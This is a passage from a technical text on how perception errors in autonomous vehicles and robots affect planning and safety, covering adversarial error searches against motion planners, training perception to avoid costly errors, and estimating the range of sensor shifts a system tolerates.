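A lost object can also delay the car's response when it returns. In the highway tests of *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), the vehicle ahead disappeared from the car's perception for more than 0.4 seconds and then came back. The controller treated it as a new object and braked 0.6 seconds late on average. The car crashed in 27.3% of runs. A tracker that recognised the returning vehicle could have restored its history and reduced the delay.

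Labels that keep changing do similar damage even when the sensors detect the object continuously. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she walked her bicycle across a road. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, the car's radar detected her about six seconds before the impact. The software could not label anyone outside a crossing as a pedestrian, so it switched her label between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. When it labelled her a vehicle or bicycle, it predicted that she would travel along the adjacent lane.

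*Blind Spot*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the software also reset its tracking of her each time it changed her label, so it failed to recognise that she was moving into the car's path. About 1.5 seconds before the impact, it planned to steer around what it took to be a stationary obstacle. It then identified a moving bicycle on a collision course and abandoned that plan. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber later told investigators its revised software would have braked more than four seconds before the impact.

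A planner can handle an uncertain label better if it receives the uncertainty as well as the most likely label. Given a 60% chance of a bicycle and a 40% chance of a pedestrian, it could slow down to allow for the path either might take. *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2026) compares two planning systems in closed-loop simulation. The system that passed this uncertainty to the planner handled complex scenarios better.

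### Where an error changes the plan

The braking controller in Pham Cong and Luong's tests shows why most errors disappear. It considers only objects that overlap a corridor 2.4 metres wide in front of the car. For each of them it calculates the deceleration needed to stop 2 metres short,

a = v² / (2 × (d − 2)),

where v is the car's speed and d the distance to the object. The largest value of a decides whether the car keeps its speed, slows down or brakes hard.

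Suppose hard braking starts at 4 metres per second squared. For a car travelling at 15 metres per second, stopping for a pedestrian 50 metres away requires a deceleration of 2.3. If the detector places the pedestrian 2 metres too close, the required deceleration rises to 2.4 and the braking command doesn't change. At 31 metres, the same error raises it from 3.9 to 4.2, so the car brakes hard. Sideways errors can also change the plan when the pedestrian is near a threshold. A pedestrian half a metre wide whose centre is 1.5 metres from the middle of the corridor is just outside it, and a 10-centimetre error can place them inside. The one-degree lidar misalignment described in the section on sensor error produced an error of 87 centimetres at 50 metres.

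The controller also absorbs errors through redundancy. If two stopped cars each require hard braking, missing one of them changes nothing.

*Check Your Blind Spots* (Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that uses the planner to direct perception. The program places a hypothetical object at each point of a grid on the road and checks whether the planner's action would change. It then examines, at high resolution, the parts of the image where an object would change the action, along with the detections that led to the current action. On three driving datasets, this reproduced the action from a full high-resolution image in about 98% of frames, using about a quarter of the pixels. The sensitive points change with speed and with the current action. If the car is already braking hard, there are none, because another object would not change this controller's action.

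Failing to detect a distant object can matter more than failing to detect a nearer one. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) analyses a car that travels at 14 metres per second and needs about 30 metres to stop. The car would hit a stationary vehicle 20 metres ahead even with perfect detection. Failing to detect a vehicle at 30 metres is worse in this analysis, because detection would have let the car stop just in time. This result depends on treating all crashes as equally bad. Detecting the nearer vehicle and braking steadily would reduce the impact speed from 14 to about 8 metres per second, which could decide whether people survive.

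### Errors that score well and cause crashes

Standard detection scores treat all errors equally despite these differences, as *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out. In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) search for the most accurate perception that still makes a planner crash, and show how unsafe a plan can be even when perception scores well.

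Let y be the true sequence of scenes and y′ the sequence that the planner receives. The function m(y′, y) scores the perception, with 1 for a perfect match. The function r is negative if the resulting drive breaks a rule, here by a collision. The search problem is

maximise m(y′, y) subject to r < 0.

The search first hides each vehicle completely to find which disappearances lead to a crash. It then repeatedly halves the range of possible start and end times to find the shortest one that still does. A random search restores detections one stretch at a time, adds small errors in position and angle, and keeps each change that raises the score and still causes a crash.

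Sadeghi and colleagues tested two planners in CARLA. To make the system robust to ordinary errors, they built a statistical model of the mistakes that BEVFusion, a strong detector, makes on the Zoe's recordings. They then adjusted the system until 100 random samples from this model caused no collisions in any of the five scenarios. The table shows the results of a search whose score included an extra penalty for long gaps.

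| Scenario | Missed detections, shortest disappearance | Missed detections, after random search | Average position error | Standard detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a car | 172 of 465 | 63 of 473 | 0.55 m | 0.78 |
| Following a car that overtakes | 69 of 682 | 35 of 709 | 0.05 m | 0.96 |
| Overtaking | 63 of 341 | 2 of 341 | 0.21 m | 0.94 |
| Right turn | 70 of 817 | 6 of 813 | 0.14 m | 0.96 |
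| Left turn | 48 of 378 | 1 of 384 | 0.12 m | 0.95 |

In the left turn, a single missed detection and position errors averaging 12 centimetres were enough to cause a crash. Most of the error sequences scored higher than 99% of BEVFusion's real results. The errors clustered when the car was close to another vehicle, and the search added almost no error to vehicles that played no part in the crash. In some cases it shifted a vehicle's detected position a little further in each frame, which misled the tracker because it removes random flicker but cannot distinguish consistent errors from real motion.

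These crashes may still be very rare. The error model gave the sequences a high likelihood, but even the most likely sequence may almost never occur. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, 100 heads in a row is the most likely sequence of 100 tosses, yet its probability is less than one in a billion billion. How rare the crashes are depends on the total probability of all the sequences that cause one, which nobody can calculate here. When Sadeghi and colleagues added random changes to their sequences, most soon stopped causing crashes, which suggests that each lies in a small region of crash-causing sequences. But 100 samples without a collision show only that the crash rate in a scenario is probably below about 3%.

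Better detectors lead to better driving on average. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023) found that standard detection scores correlate strongly with closed-loop driving performance in simulation, more strongly than a score based on changes to the planned path. Engineers can therefore use a detection score to choose between detectors, but a high score does not rule out a crash in a particular scene. To cause such a crash with a physical attack, an attacker would have to find a patch or light pattern that produces detection errors at the right moments.

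End-to-end planners can plan a path into an object even when they have detected it. In *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), such cases made up 71% to 85% of the collisions in planned paths. Another 10.6% to 20.7% involved an object that the planner's perception had missed.

### Plausible errors from a learned model

The error model in Sadeghi's experiment treats each object separately and produces no false detections. Real detectors often report one car twice, or misjudge a whole row of parked cars in the same way. In *EMPERROR*, Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues (2025) trained a generator to imitate such patterns. It takes a map and the true positions of all objects, and outputs a list of detections like those a particular detector might produce.

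A set of random numbers, z, controls the errors for each object. For every scene, the generator predicts a mean and a standard deviation for each number. The search changes z to bring the planned path as close as possible to another road user, but keeps every number within kappa standard deviations of its mean. This limit is similar to the epsilon bound in a pixel attack, but it restricts how unusual an error is instead of how large.

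The planner tested was simple and learned from human driving. The table gives the share of scenes in which its planned path for the next three seconds hit another road user.

| Imitated detector | Real detections | Typical generated errors | Worst found, kappa = 1 | Worst found, kappa = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 3.40% | 3.56% | 4.27% | 5.88% |
| BEVFormer | 3.20% | 3.36% | 4.47% | 6.20% |
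| StreamPETR | 3.40% | 3.58% | 4.77% | 6.28% |

The first two columns are close, which supports using the generator in place of the detector. At kappa = 3, the search raised the collision rate by 65% to 85% compared with typical generated errors. Most of the new collisions came from sudden braking or acceleration, for example when the planner pulled away in stationary traffic. The errors that caused these collisions were generally no larger than DETR3D's real errors.

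The result for kappa = 1 is more convincing evidence of a weakness than the result for kappa = 3. Each object has 32 random numbers, and a typical draw of all 32 lies about √32, or 5.7, standard deviations from the mean. No point within the kappa = 1 limit lies farther away than that, so the search found an unlucky combination of values without needing unusually large deviations. With kappa = 3, some allowed points are three times as far from the mean, although the search also penalizes unlikely values. Neither result estimates how often crashes would happen on the road, because the search looks for the worst case in each scene.

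The planner had a baseline collision rate above 3%, so it was far from a finished product. The test is also open loop, so a bad plan counts as a collision even if the car would have corrected it a moment later.

### Training perception to avoid costly errors

Engineers can train the detector to prioritize avoiding the errors that matter most. In *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022) define a risk rho(s, e), the expected future cost if perception makes error e in state s now and errors of the usual kind from then on. They calculate it by working backwards from the outcomes of simulated situations. If they do not trust their model of future errors, they can set the calculation to average only the worst outcomes.

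The first example is a pole that a motor has to keep upright, using camera images. Suppose the pole leans 0.2 radians to the right. Estimates of 0.4 and 0 are equally wrong, so ordinary training penalises them equally. But an estimate of 0.4 makes the motor push in the correct direction, while an estimate of 0 makes it do nothing as the pole falls. Adding rho to the training loss favours safer errors. It raised the average time before the pole fell too far from 234 steps to 492, out of a maximum of 500.

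The risk can also determine which images to collect. Corso and colleagues give each state the weight

w(s) = max over e of rho(s, e) − rho(s, 0),

which is the extra risk from the worst error compared with no error. The weight is low when nothing can go wrong, and also when a crash is certain whatever the camera shows. It is highest when there is just enough time to act. This is the same reasoning that made the vehicle at 30 metres the most important one to detect.

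Both methods were tested on a simulated aircraft that uses a camera to detect other aircraft and climbs or descends to avoid them. Each of the 1,000 test encounters would end in a near collision if the aircraft did nothing. A near collision meant passing within 50 metres vertically and 100 metres horizontally. Choosing training images by risk reduced near collisions by 33% compared with a detector trained on evenly spread images. Adding the new training loss increased the reduction to 37%, so most of the benefit came from the choice of images.

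The aircraft example counts only missed aircraft as risky and treats false alarms as a matter of efficiency. That is less reasonable for a car, where needless hard braking can cause a rear-end collision. The method also assumes that perception errors depend only on the current state, which excludes trackers. It therefore could not represent how harm grows over nine misses in a row unless engineers added the number of recent misses to the state. In all the encounters, the aircraft flew in straight lines. Corso and colleagues stress that the method does not guarantee safety.

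### The shift a system causes itself

So far the shift has come from outside, but a car also chooses its next input through its own actions. Let o(s) be the sensor data from state s, f the perception-planning system and h the function that gives the next state. Then

x_next = o(h(s, f(x))).

The distribution of inputs therefore depends on f. Any change to the system, even an improvement, can take it to positions where nobody has tested its perception.

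In *Perceive With Confidence*, Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024) measured this effect with a simulated four-legged robot that crosses a room full of chairs. A detector draws a box around each chair, and the planner keeps the robot out of the boxes. The boxes are often too small, so Dixit and colleagues enlarge them by a fixed margin calculated from 400 sample rooms. Averaging the detector's errors over many positions in each room gives a margin of 5 centimetres. Their own method instead uses the error at the worst position in each room, which gives 75 centimetres.

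They then raised the planner's weight on the remaining distance to the goal from 1 to 10. They measured the resulting shift as a Kullback–Leibler divergence between the positions the robot visited and those used to choose the margin. This measure is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ. A run counts as a misdetection if the robot marked part of a chair as free space at any point.

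| Margin from | Planner weight | Shift | Runs with a misdetection | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average position | 1 | 2.09 | 54% | 14% |
| Average position | 10 | 2.72 | 64% | 2% |
| Worst position | 1 | 1.48 | 0% | 0% |
| Worst position | 10 | 2.04 | 2% | 0% |

The new weight increased the shift in both versions. With the smaller margin, misdetections also rose, from 54% to 64%, while collisions fell from 14% to 2%. Both can happen together because a missed chair does no harm if the robot's path leads elsewhere. With 100 rooms per setting, the rise in misdetections could be chance, but the fall in collisions is unlikely to be. The table is therefore better evidence that a planner setting changes safety than that a larger shift causes more misdetections.

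The margin for the worst position works because it does not depend on where the planner sends the robot, but it leaves the robot less space to move through. In tests with a real robot in 30 room layouts, it left only 0.4 metres free in passages about 1.8 metres wide. The robot still avoided collisions in 90% of the runs, while the version with the smaller margin hit a chair in half of them.

A planner can also shift its inputs through the car's speed. Most planners produce a path several seconds long, but the car follows only the first part before the planner produces a new one. In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) further trained an existing planner with a reward for the quality of the whole path. Its open-loop score rose from 0.698 to 0.809, but in closed-loop simulation its success rate fell from 82.2% to 78.1% and its collision rate rose from 4.4% to 12.2%.

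They trace the problem to a small error in speed at the start of each path. The error hardly affects the score of the whole path, but the car repeats it each time it replans. Suppose the car replans every half second and gains an extra 0.2 metres per second each time. After six seconds, a car that should be travelling at 15 metres per second is travelling at 17.4. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, it needs almost 22 metres to stop instead of 16.

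The remedy was to train the planner on the results of its own plans. Zhu and colleagues kept the recorded camera images but replaced the recorded speed and position with those that the planner's commands would have produced. They also rewarded speed changes within the range of human drivers. The success rate rose to 95.2%. Recorded images were good enough because the car stays close to the recorded path for a few seconds. Over longer periods, as in the Zoe's slow drift towards the kerb, the images would have to change too.

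### From recordings to a moving car

Few researchers have had a car with which to check whether tests on recordings predict failures on the road. For *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco used a Volkswagen Passat. They tested 72 perturbations, 41 of camera images and 31 of lidar scans, at several severity levels, first on recordings, then on the car's computers, and finally on live sensor data while the car drove along a public street.

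The camera images went to a small network that outputs only a steering command. The lidar scans went to a modular system that uses a fixed geometric rule to group nearby points into objects, then plans a path around them. The car drove at 20 km/h along a 450-metre street with three curves, no lane markings and parked cars that partly blocked the lane.

The tests on recordings measured how much each perturbation changed the steering command or how many of the original lidar detections remained. Averages hid some large errors. Changing the white balance barely affected the average steering command, but in at least one frame it changed the command by about a sixth of a full turn of the steering wheel.

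The test on the car's computers checked whether each camera perturbation finished within 33 milliseconds and each lidar perturbation within 200. Five camera perturbations, including fog, were too slow. Two detailed simulations of snow in lidar scans took about 22 and 36 seconds per scan, while a simple approximation took under 2 milliseconds. The road test therefore left out some of the most physically detailed perturbations.

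Each road test began at the highest level and moved to lower ones only after a failure. The steering network completed its route at the highest level for 21 of the 36 camera perturbations that were fast enough, while the lidar system did so for only 4 of 20. The two systems also differ in design and task, so these figures do not show that cameras are more robust than lidar.

Some perturbations that looked mild on recordings caused failures on the road. JPEG compression changed the steering command only moderately on average, but at the three highest levels the car steered too sharply and failed. Random spikes of noise in the lidar scan left more than 96% of detections intact, yet the car failed at every level. Randomly thinning the scan removed about a quarter of the detections, but the car still completed the route at the highest level.

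Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest that the lidar failures may have occurred because vehicles briefly disappeared and reappeared between frames during the road tests, which kept the planner from settling on a path. In the successful runs, the system detected at least 94% of vehicles within 5 metres on average, but an average detection rate does not show such gaps. The explanation fits the earlier results on tracking, but the study did not test it separately.

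For the camera system, the rank correlation between steering error on recordings and failure on the road was 0.56 (uncertainty range 0.46 to 0.64), where 1 would mean identical rankings. For the lidar system, the correlation between lost detections and failure was 0.40 (0.16 to 0.61). The ranges overlap, so the data do not establish that recordings predict failure better for cameras than for lidar.

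For the camera system, none of the five worst combinations of perturbation and level on recordings were among the five worst on the road, an overlap of 0.00. For the lidar system, two of the five were, an overlap of 0.40. The 119 road runs were about one per combination. With so few runs and many failures, the choice of the worst five on the road may be partly arbitrary, which makes the overlap weaker evidence than the correlation. Both measures still suggest that engineers should not use recordings alone to decide which perturbations to try on a car.

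The road tests began at the highest perturbation level and stopped once the car completed the route, which also presumes that weaker perturbations are safer. With a filter that reduces the image to its edges, however, the steering error on recordings was larger at the lower levels. The car completed the route at the highest level, so it was never driven at the lower ones. A system can tolerate a strong perturbation but fail at a weaker one, and tests run in this order will miss that failure.

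### What training on perturbed images achieved

The same perturbations were more useful for training. Lambertenghi and colleagues added one copy of each training image, altered by a random perturbation at a random level, and trained the steering network on the enlarged set. They then drove the full street three times with each network in normal conditions and three times in each of four real adverse conditions: a wet road, mud on the windscreen, low sun and raindrops.

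The retrained network completed all 15 runs, 3 in normal conditions and 12 in adverse conditions. The original network completed all 3 normal runs but only 1 adverse run, on the wet road. In normal conditions, the retrained network also steered more smoothly and stayed closer to the usual path.

A difference of 12 to 1 is too large to attribute to chance, even with only three runs in each condition. It is much less certain how far the result extends, because both networks were tested on the same street where they had been trained, although in a different season, and a network that only steers at a fixed speed is far simpler than a complete driving system. The experiment also had no third network trained on twice as many ordinary images, so it does not show how much of the gain came from the perturbations themselves.

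Artificial raindrops gave a false impression of safety when used as a test, but they can still be useful in training. The original network completed its route with artificial raindrops at the highest level. With real raindrops, on the somewhat longer full street, it failed all three times, after 35% to 61% of the distance. A network trained on images with artificial raindrops, among many others, drove with real raindrops without a failure.

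## Estimating the set of shifts a system tolerates

The road tests with the Passat covered only a few fixed levels of each perturbation. A fuller description of robustness would include every value of epsilon at which the system still performs acceptably. Deglurkar and colleagues define this tolerated set as

S = {epsilon : F(epsilon) < c},

where F(epsilon) is the average cost when p_epsilon changes every input, and c is a limit that the engineers choose. Their robustness score is the size of S as a share of the range they search. If they search brightness changes from −100 to 100 and F stays below c from −60 to 40, the size is 0.5.

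Nobody has a formula for F, and measuring it at a single value of epsilon means running the whole system many times. The method therefore measures F at a few values and estimates the rest:

1. Choose a range for epsilon and lay a fine grid over it.
2. Pick a value of epsilon, apply p_epsilon to a sample of inputs from D, run the system on each, and average the costs.
3. After several such measurements, fit a Gaussian process. For every grid point, it gives an estimate mu of F and a standard deviation sigma.
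4. Keep the grid points where mu + beta × sigma < c.
5. If time allows, choose another value of epsilon with a rule called MILE and return to step 2.
6. Divide the number of grid points kept by the total number.

Deglurkar and colleagues require 90% confidence, which makes beta about 1.28, because a normal variable falls below its mean plus 1.28 standard deviations 90% of the time.

### Estimating F between measurements

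A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over curves. Engineers start with a prior, which consists of an average curve, a typical deviation from it, and a correlation between the values of F at any two values of epsilon. The correlation is stronger when the two values of epsilon are closer, so measuring F at one of them also gives information about F at nearby ones.

Suppose the prior has mean m and standard deviation s everywhere, and engineers make one exact measurement, y. At another value of epsilon, where F has correlation rho with the measured value,

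mu = m + rho × (y − m) and sigma = s × √(1 − rho²).

The table uses m = 0.4, s = 0.1 and c = 0.45, and assumes a measurement of 0.2 at epsilon = 0.

| Correlation with F(0) | mu | sigma | mu + 1.28 × sigma | Keep? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.22 | 0.044 | 0.28 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.087 | 0.41 | Yes |
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.098 | 0.49 | No |

At the point in the last row, the estimate of F is below the limit, but the uncertainty is too large to keep the point. With several noisy measurements, the formulas become

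mu = m + kᵀ(K + vI)⁻¹(y − m) and sigma² = s² − kᵀ(K + vI)⁻¹k.

Here y is the vector of measurements, K is the matrix of covariances between the values of F at the measured points, and k is the vector of covariances between those values and F at the new point. The variance of the measurement noise is v, and I is the identity matrix.

The rule for keeping points is deliberately cautious. *Robust Super-Level Set Estimation using Gaussian Processes* (Zanette, Zhang and Kochenderfer, 2018) proves that such a rule minimises the expected penalty for misclassifying a point if the two kinds of mistake are suitably weighted. At 90% confidence, wrongly including a point counts nine times as much as wrongly leaving one out. The 90% applies to each grid point separately, not to the whole set, and holds only if the prior is reasonable.

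### Choosing the next measurement

MILE (maximum improvement in level-set estimation) chooses the measurement expected to add the most grid points to the estimated set. Zanette and colleagues developed it for functions that must stay above a limit, and the same reasoning works for costs that must stay below a limit.

Engineers can calculate the expected gain before they measure anything. The new standard deviation at each grid point, sigma_new, depends on where they measure but not on the result. The result only shifts the estimate mu, by a random amount with standard deviation

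d = |covariance of F at the grid point and at the candidate| / √(sigma² at the candidate + v).

The expected number of points kept after the measurement is therefore

sum over grid points of Φ((c − mu − beta × sigma_new) / d),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. In the example, an exact measurement at the point in the last row would reduce its sigma to zero. It would then join the set if the result was below 0.45, which has a probability of about 82%.

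If the prior already places every point in the set, no measurement can make the set larger, so MILE may keep measuring the same favourable spot and never find another region that fails. Zanette and colleagues fix this with a revised rule, RMILE, which gives every candidate at least a small score in proportion to its uncertainty. RMILE did better than MILE on a standard test function, especially when the noise was ten times the assumed level.

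Other rules spread their measurements more widely to reduce uncertainty about where F crosses the limit. Zanette and colleagues compared RMILE with two of these rules on a simulation of 20 cars, to find how precisely the cars must control their acceleration to keep hard braking rare. With only 20 measurements, RMILE concentrated more of them in the promising region, which reduced the noise there and identified a safe region with more confidence. This suits cases where few measurements are possible, but engineers looking for unexpected failures far from normal conditions need wider coverage.

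### Brightness and four runway trackers

Deglurkar and colleagues first applied the method to the aircraft system that detects vehicles on the runway. Its detector gives each possible vehicle a confidence score between 0 and 1, and a tracker determines when repeated detections count as a real object. They compared four trackers, each paired with the same detector.

The baseline tracker ignores the confidence scores. It starts a track when enough frames contain a detection and ends it after a set number of frames without one. The other three use a sequential probability ratio test. For each new observation, they calculate the ratio of its probability if the object exists to its probability if it does not. They multiply these ratios together and start or end a track when the product crosses a limit. The Naive tracker uses confidence / (1 − confidence) as the ratio, so a score of 0.8 multiplies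 the product by 4 and a score of 0.2 divides it by 4. The Regression and Histogram trackers estimate the ratio from the mean and variance of recent scores. Regression uses linear models, and Histogram uses lookup tables built from earlier data.

They measured F at 11 brightness changes, with 15 draws of a landing scenario at each. Because there was only one parameter, 11 values covered the range well enough without MILE. The limits c were 0.45 for the miss rate, 0.11 for the false positive rate and 0.39 for position error. In the table, "size" is the size of S and "cost" is the average cost on unaltered images.

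| Measure | Baseline | Naive | Regression | Histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses: size | 0.927 | 0.218 | 0.774 | 0.823 |
| Misses: cost | 0.217 | 0.286 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
| False positives: size | 0.798 | 0.0 | 0.556 | 0.169 |
| False positives: cost | 0.048 | 0.032 | 0.075 | 0.079 |
| Position error: size | 0.0 | 0.315 | 0.218 | 0.185 |
| Position error: cost | 0.395 | 0.379 | 0.398 | 0.395 |

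Using the confidence scores made the system more robust on position error and less robust on the other two costs. Deglurkar and colleagues suggest that when a brightness change makes the detector miss a vehicle or report a false one, no tracker can do much to recover. The Naive tracker often ends a track as soon as the confidence drops. They think this keeps its positions close to the latest detections, but the tracker also has the highest miss rate.

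A system can perform better on unaltered images and still tolerate fewer shifts. The Histogram tracker missed fewer vehicles than the baseline on unaltered images, but the set of shifts it tolerates, as measured by misses, is smaller.

The tolerated set need not contain the unaltered case. The Regression and Histogram trackers have position errors of 0.398 and 0.395 at epsilon = 0, above the limit of 0.39, yet their tolerated sets are not empty. A change in brightness may lower the average error by hiding faint, distant vehicles, which are the hardest to locate. The result could also be due to chance, because both errors exceed the limit by less than 0.01 and each comes from only 15 draws. Engineers should therefore report F(0) alongside the size of S.

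Conversely, the estimated size of the Naive tracker's set is zero, even though its false positive rate on unaltered images is 0.032, far below the limit of 0.11. To keep epsilon = 0 in the set with an estimate of 0.032, the uncertainty sigma would have to be below (0.11 − 0.032) / 1.28, or about 0.06. Either sigma was larger than that or the fitted curve lay well above the measured cost. A size of zero therefore means only that the method could not confirm any tolerated value.

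The estimate of S also depends on the limit c. All four position errors on unaltered images lie between 0.379 and 0.398, so every tracker would pass at epsilon = 0 if c were 0.40 instead of 0.39. Engineers can recalculate S for many values of c from the same measurements and plot its size against c to see whether a ranking changes with the limit.

### Errors in another car's recorded motion

For the driving system, Deglurkar and colleagues changed the last recorded acceleration and steering rate of the nearest road user. The system's learned forecaster, Trajectron++, outputs several possible future paths, each with a probability. They derived two measures of uncertainty from this output and scaled both to between 0 and 1. Path uncertainty measures how spread out the most likely path is. Choice uncertainty measures how evenly the probability is divided among the paths.

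They combined each measure with two planners, which made four designs in addition to a baseline that ignores uncertainty. The baseline planner minimises a weighted sum of costs for collision risk, distance from the goal, position and heading in the lane, and control effort. The avoiding planner multiplies the collision cost by e^(alpha × u), where u is the uncertainty and alpha is a constant, so it stays farther from a road user whose path is uncertain. The lane-keeping planner minimises

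u × (collision + goal) + (lane position + lane heading + effort) / (1 − u).

Each resulting path has an overall cost and a safety cost. The overall cost is the baseline planner's weighted sum. The safety cost is the negative of the smallest distance to any other road user, so lower is better. Both are measured relative to a system that knows the other road user's true future path, so a negative cost means the path did better than that system's. The limits were 0.05 for the overall cost and 0.02 for the safety cost.

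Each measurement of F used 12,452 driving situations from the Zoe's recordings and took about 15 minutes. The first 15 values of epsilon were random, and MILE chose the next 20. At that rate, 35 measurements take almost nine hours, while measuring F at all of the final grid's approximately 210,000 points would take about six years.

| Design | Overall: size | Overall: cost at epsilon = 0 | Safety: size | Safety: cost at epsilon = 0 |
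|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.092 | 0.0144 | 0.036 | 0.0046 |
| Path uncertainty, avoiding | 0.0 | −0.0076 | 0.036 | 0.0038 |
| Path uncertainty, lane-keeping | 1.0 | −0.0049 | 0.0 | 0.0777 |
| Choice uncertainty, avoiding | 0.084 | 0.0290 | 0.073 | −0.0263 |
| Choice uncertainty, lane-keeping | 1.0 | −0.0019 | 0.0 | 0.0828 |

For each cost, at least one design that uses uncertainty beats the baseline in both performance and robustness. Deglurkar and colleagues rightly emphasise this, because it shows that robustness need not reduce normal performance. But no design has a larger tolerated set than the baseline on both costs. The avoiding planner with choice uncertainty doubles the size of the tolerated set for safety, but its overall cost at epsilon = 0 also doubles.

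The lane-keeping designs tolerate every error on one cost and none on the other, perhaps because the planner gives the forecast little weight. Its formula multiplies the weight of collisions, relative to the lane terms, by u × (1 − u). This factor is at most one quarter, at u = 0.5, and falls to zero when the forecaster is completely certain or completely uncertain. Errors in the forecast therefore hardly change the planner's path. If a planner ignored the shifted input altogether, F would be constant and S would be either the whole range or empty. So a large S can mean that the system handles a shift well, or only that it makes little use of the input.

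The avoiding planner with path uncertainty has an empty estimated set on the overall cost, even though its cost at epsilon = 0 is well below the limit. As with the Naive tracker, the method failed to confirm any tolerated value. The prior can also shift the result in the other direction, towards passing. Its mean was zero for this system, below both limits, so the estimate moves towards a passing value away from the measurements, and only the uncertainty term keeps untested points out of the set.

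The shape of S gives information that its size does not. For the overall cost, the sets that cover only part of the range lie mostly where the steering error is negative. Deglurkar and colleagues found that Trajectron++ predicts better there, perhaps because of a bias in its training data, and that the predicted path is less likely to cross the car's own. Engineers could use this information to decide which recordings to collect next.

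### Closed-loop estimates

Deglurkar and colleagues name the open-loop assumption as a limitation of their work. In *Efficient Determination of Safety Requirements for Perception Systems*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2023) estimate a similar set in closed loop. Their parameters describe how well perception works rather than how the input changes, and they score each parameter setting by the probability that a whole simulated episode ends in failure. Designers of a perception system can use the resulting set as a requirement to aim for.

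The first example is a pendulum that a motor keeps upright using estimates of its angle and speed. The two parameters are the standard deviations of the errors in those estimates. An episode fails if the pendulum ever leans more than 45 degrees, and the limit is a 10% chance of failure. The reference answer came from simulating 10,000 episodes at each point of a 21 by 21 grid, or 4.41 million in total. A Gaussian process with MILE found most of the tolerated set in about 5,000 episodes and included no point where the chance of failure exceeded the limit.

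This approach runs the same number of episodes for every measurement, even when fewer would be enough. A threshold bandit instead runs one episode at a time and chooses which grid point to test next. If all success probabilities were equally likely at the start, then after p successes and q failures at a point, its success probability has a Beta(1 + p, 1 + q) distribution. With no failures, 28 successes are enough for 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 10%. This method also found most of the set in about 5,000 episodes, and wrongly included one point.

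The threshold bandit does not use results from neighbouring points. Katz and colleagues therefore developed smoothing bandits, which also count neighbours' results towards each point, giving less weight to more distant ones. If four neighbours have 12 successes each and a weight of 0.6, they contribute 28.8 successes, enough to accept a point where no episodes have been run. This method found most of the pendulum's set in only 500 episodes. After 2,000, it had wrongly included two points.

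Sharing results between neighbouring points is risky near the edge of the set, because successes at points that pass can make the estimated failure probability too low at a nearby point that fails. To limit this, Katz and colleagues estimate a separate sharing distance for each point, based on how well its neighbours' results predict its own. The distance is shorter where the failure probability changes quickly.

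They also tested the methods on an aircraft that uses a camera to avoid other aircraft. For distances r between 200 and 1,000 metres, they model the probability of detection as

P(r) = y0 × (1 − r/x0),

and set it to zero elsewhere. The three parameters are x0, which controls how quickly detection gets worse with distance, y0, which sets its overall level, and the camera's horizontal field of view, from 30 to 100 degrees. With x0 = 2,000 metres and y0 = 1, the camera detects an aircraft 500 metres away 75% of the time. They chose the line to lie at or below the detection rates of two real networks, and it did produce more near collisions than those networks in 200 simulated encounters. Their limit was a 30% chance of a near collision per encounter, which is suitable for comparing estimation methods but far too high for aircraft in service.

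The reference answer took 10,000 encounters at each of 3,528 grid points, about 35 million in total. In five trials of each method, smoothing bandits with learned distances were the most efficient on both the pendulum and the aircraft. More than 95% of the points they classed as tolerated were correct, as intended. The Gaussian process missed many tolerated points near the edge when each measurement used only 100 episodes. An estimate of a 10% failure rate from 100 episodes has a standard error of 3 percentage points, which helps explain the misses. Using 5,000 episodes per measurement reduced the standard error to about 0.4 points but made the method much slower. Smoothing bandits suit costs that record success or failure, while a Gaussian process is the more natural choice for a continuous cost such as distance.

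Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, searched for the lighting conditions that a simulated aircraft could tolerate when landing with a camera. The conditions varied in ambient light strength, from 0.2 to 1.2 with 1.0 as normal, and in the sun's angle relative to the runway. They started with the full range and removed conditions until they could show that the aircraft would stay within its approach path under the remaining ones, provided perception errors stayed within estimated bounds.

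The estimated set has an irregular shape. With nearly normal ambient light, a sun angle of 0.25 to 0.4 radians causes glare that hides the runway's features. But when ambient light is only 0.4 to 0.6, sun from the same angle makes up for the dimness and the aircraft lands reliably. Testing each parameter alone would therefore give the wrong answer for this combination. The size of S also does not indicate its shape, because a set with a hole near normal conditions can be as large as one without.

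### Size depends on units and range

The size of S depends on the scale on which engineers measure epsilon. Suppose epsilon ranges from 0 to 1 and a system tolerates every value below 0.25, so the size of S is 0.25. If engineers instead use the parameter u, where epsilon = u², the same system tolerates every u below 0.5, and the size of S becomes 0.5.

The share of fog conditions that a car tolerates depends on whether engineers describe fog by visibility or by the extinction coefficient beta, which is about 3 divided by visibility. Suppose a car copes with any visibility above 100 metres, and a test covers 50 to 500 metres. The car tolerates 89% of the tested range in visibility (400 of 450 metres), but only 44% of the same range in beta.

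A change of scale can also reverse a ranking. If design A tolerates values from 0 to 0.25 and design B tolerates values from 0.7 to 1, B has the larger set, 0.3 against 0.25. With u as the parameter, A has the larger set, 0.5 against about 0.16.

The safety score depends just as much on the range of shifts considered. In the driving study, the steering error runs from −π to π. If this is a turning rate in radians per second, the limits are half a turn per second, and a car turning that fast at 10 metres per second would need a sideways acceleration of more than three times gravity. Halving both ranges would quarter the area and raise the baseline's score from 0.036 to 0.144, provided that its tolerated set lies inside the smaller area.

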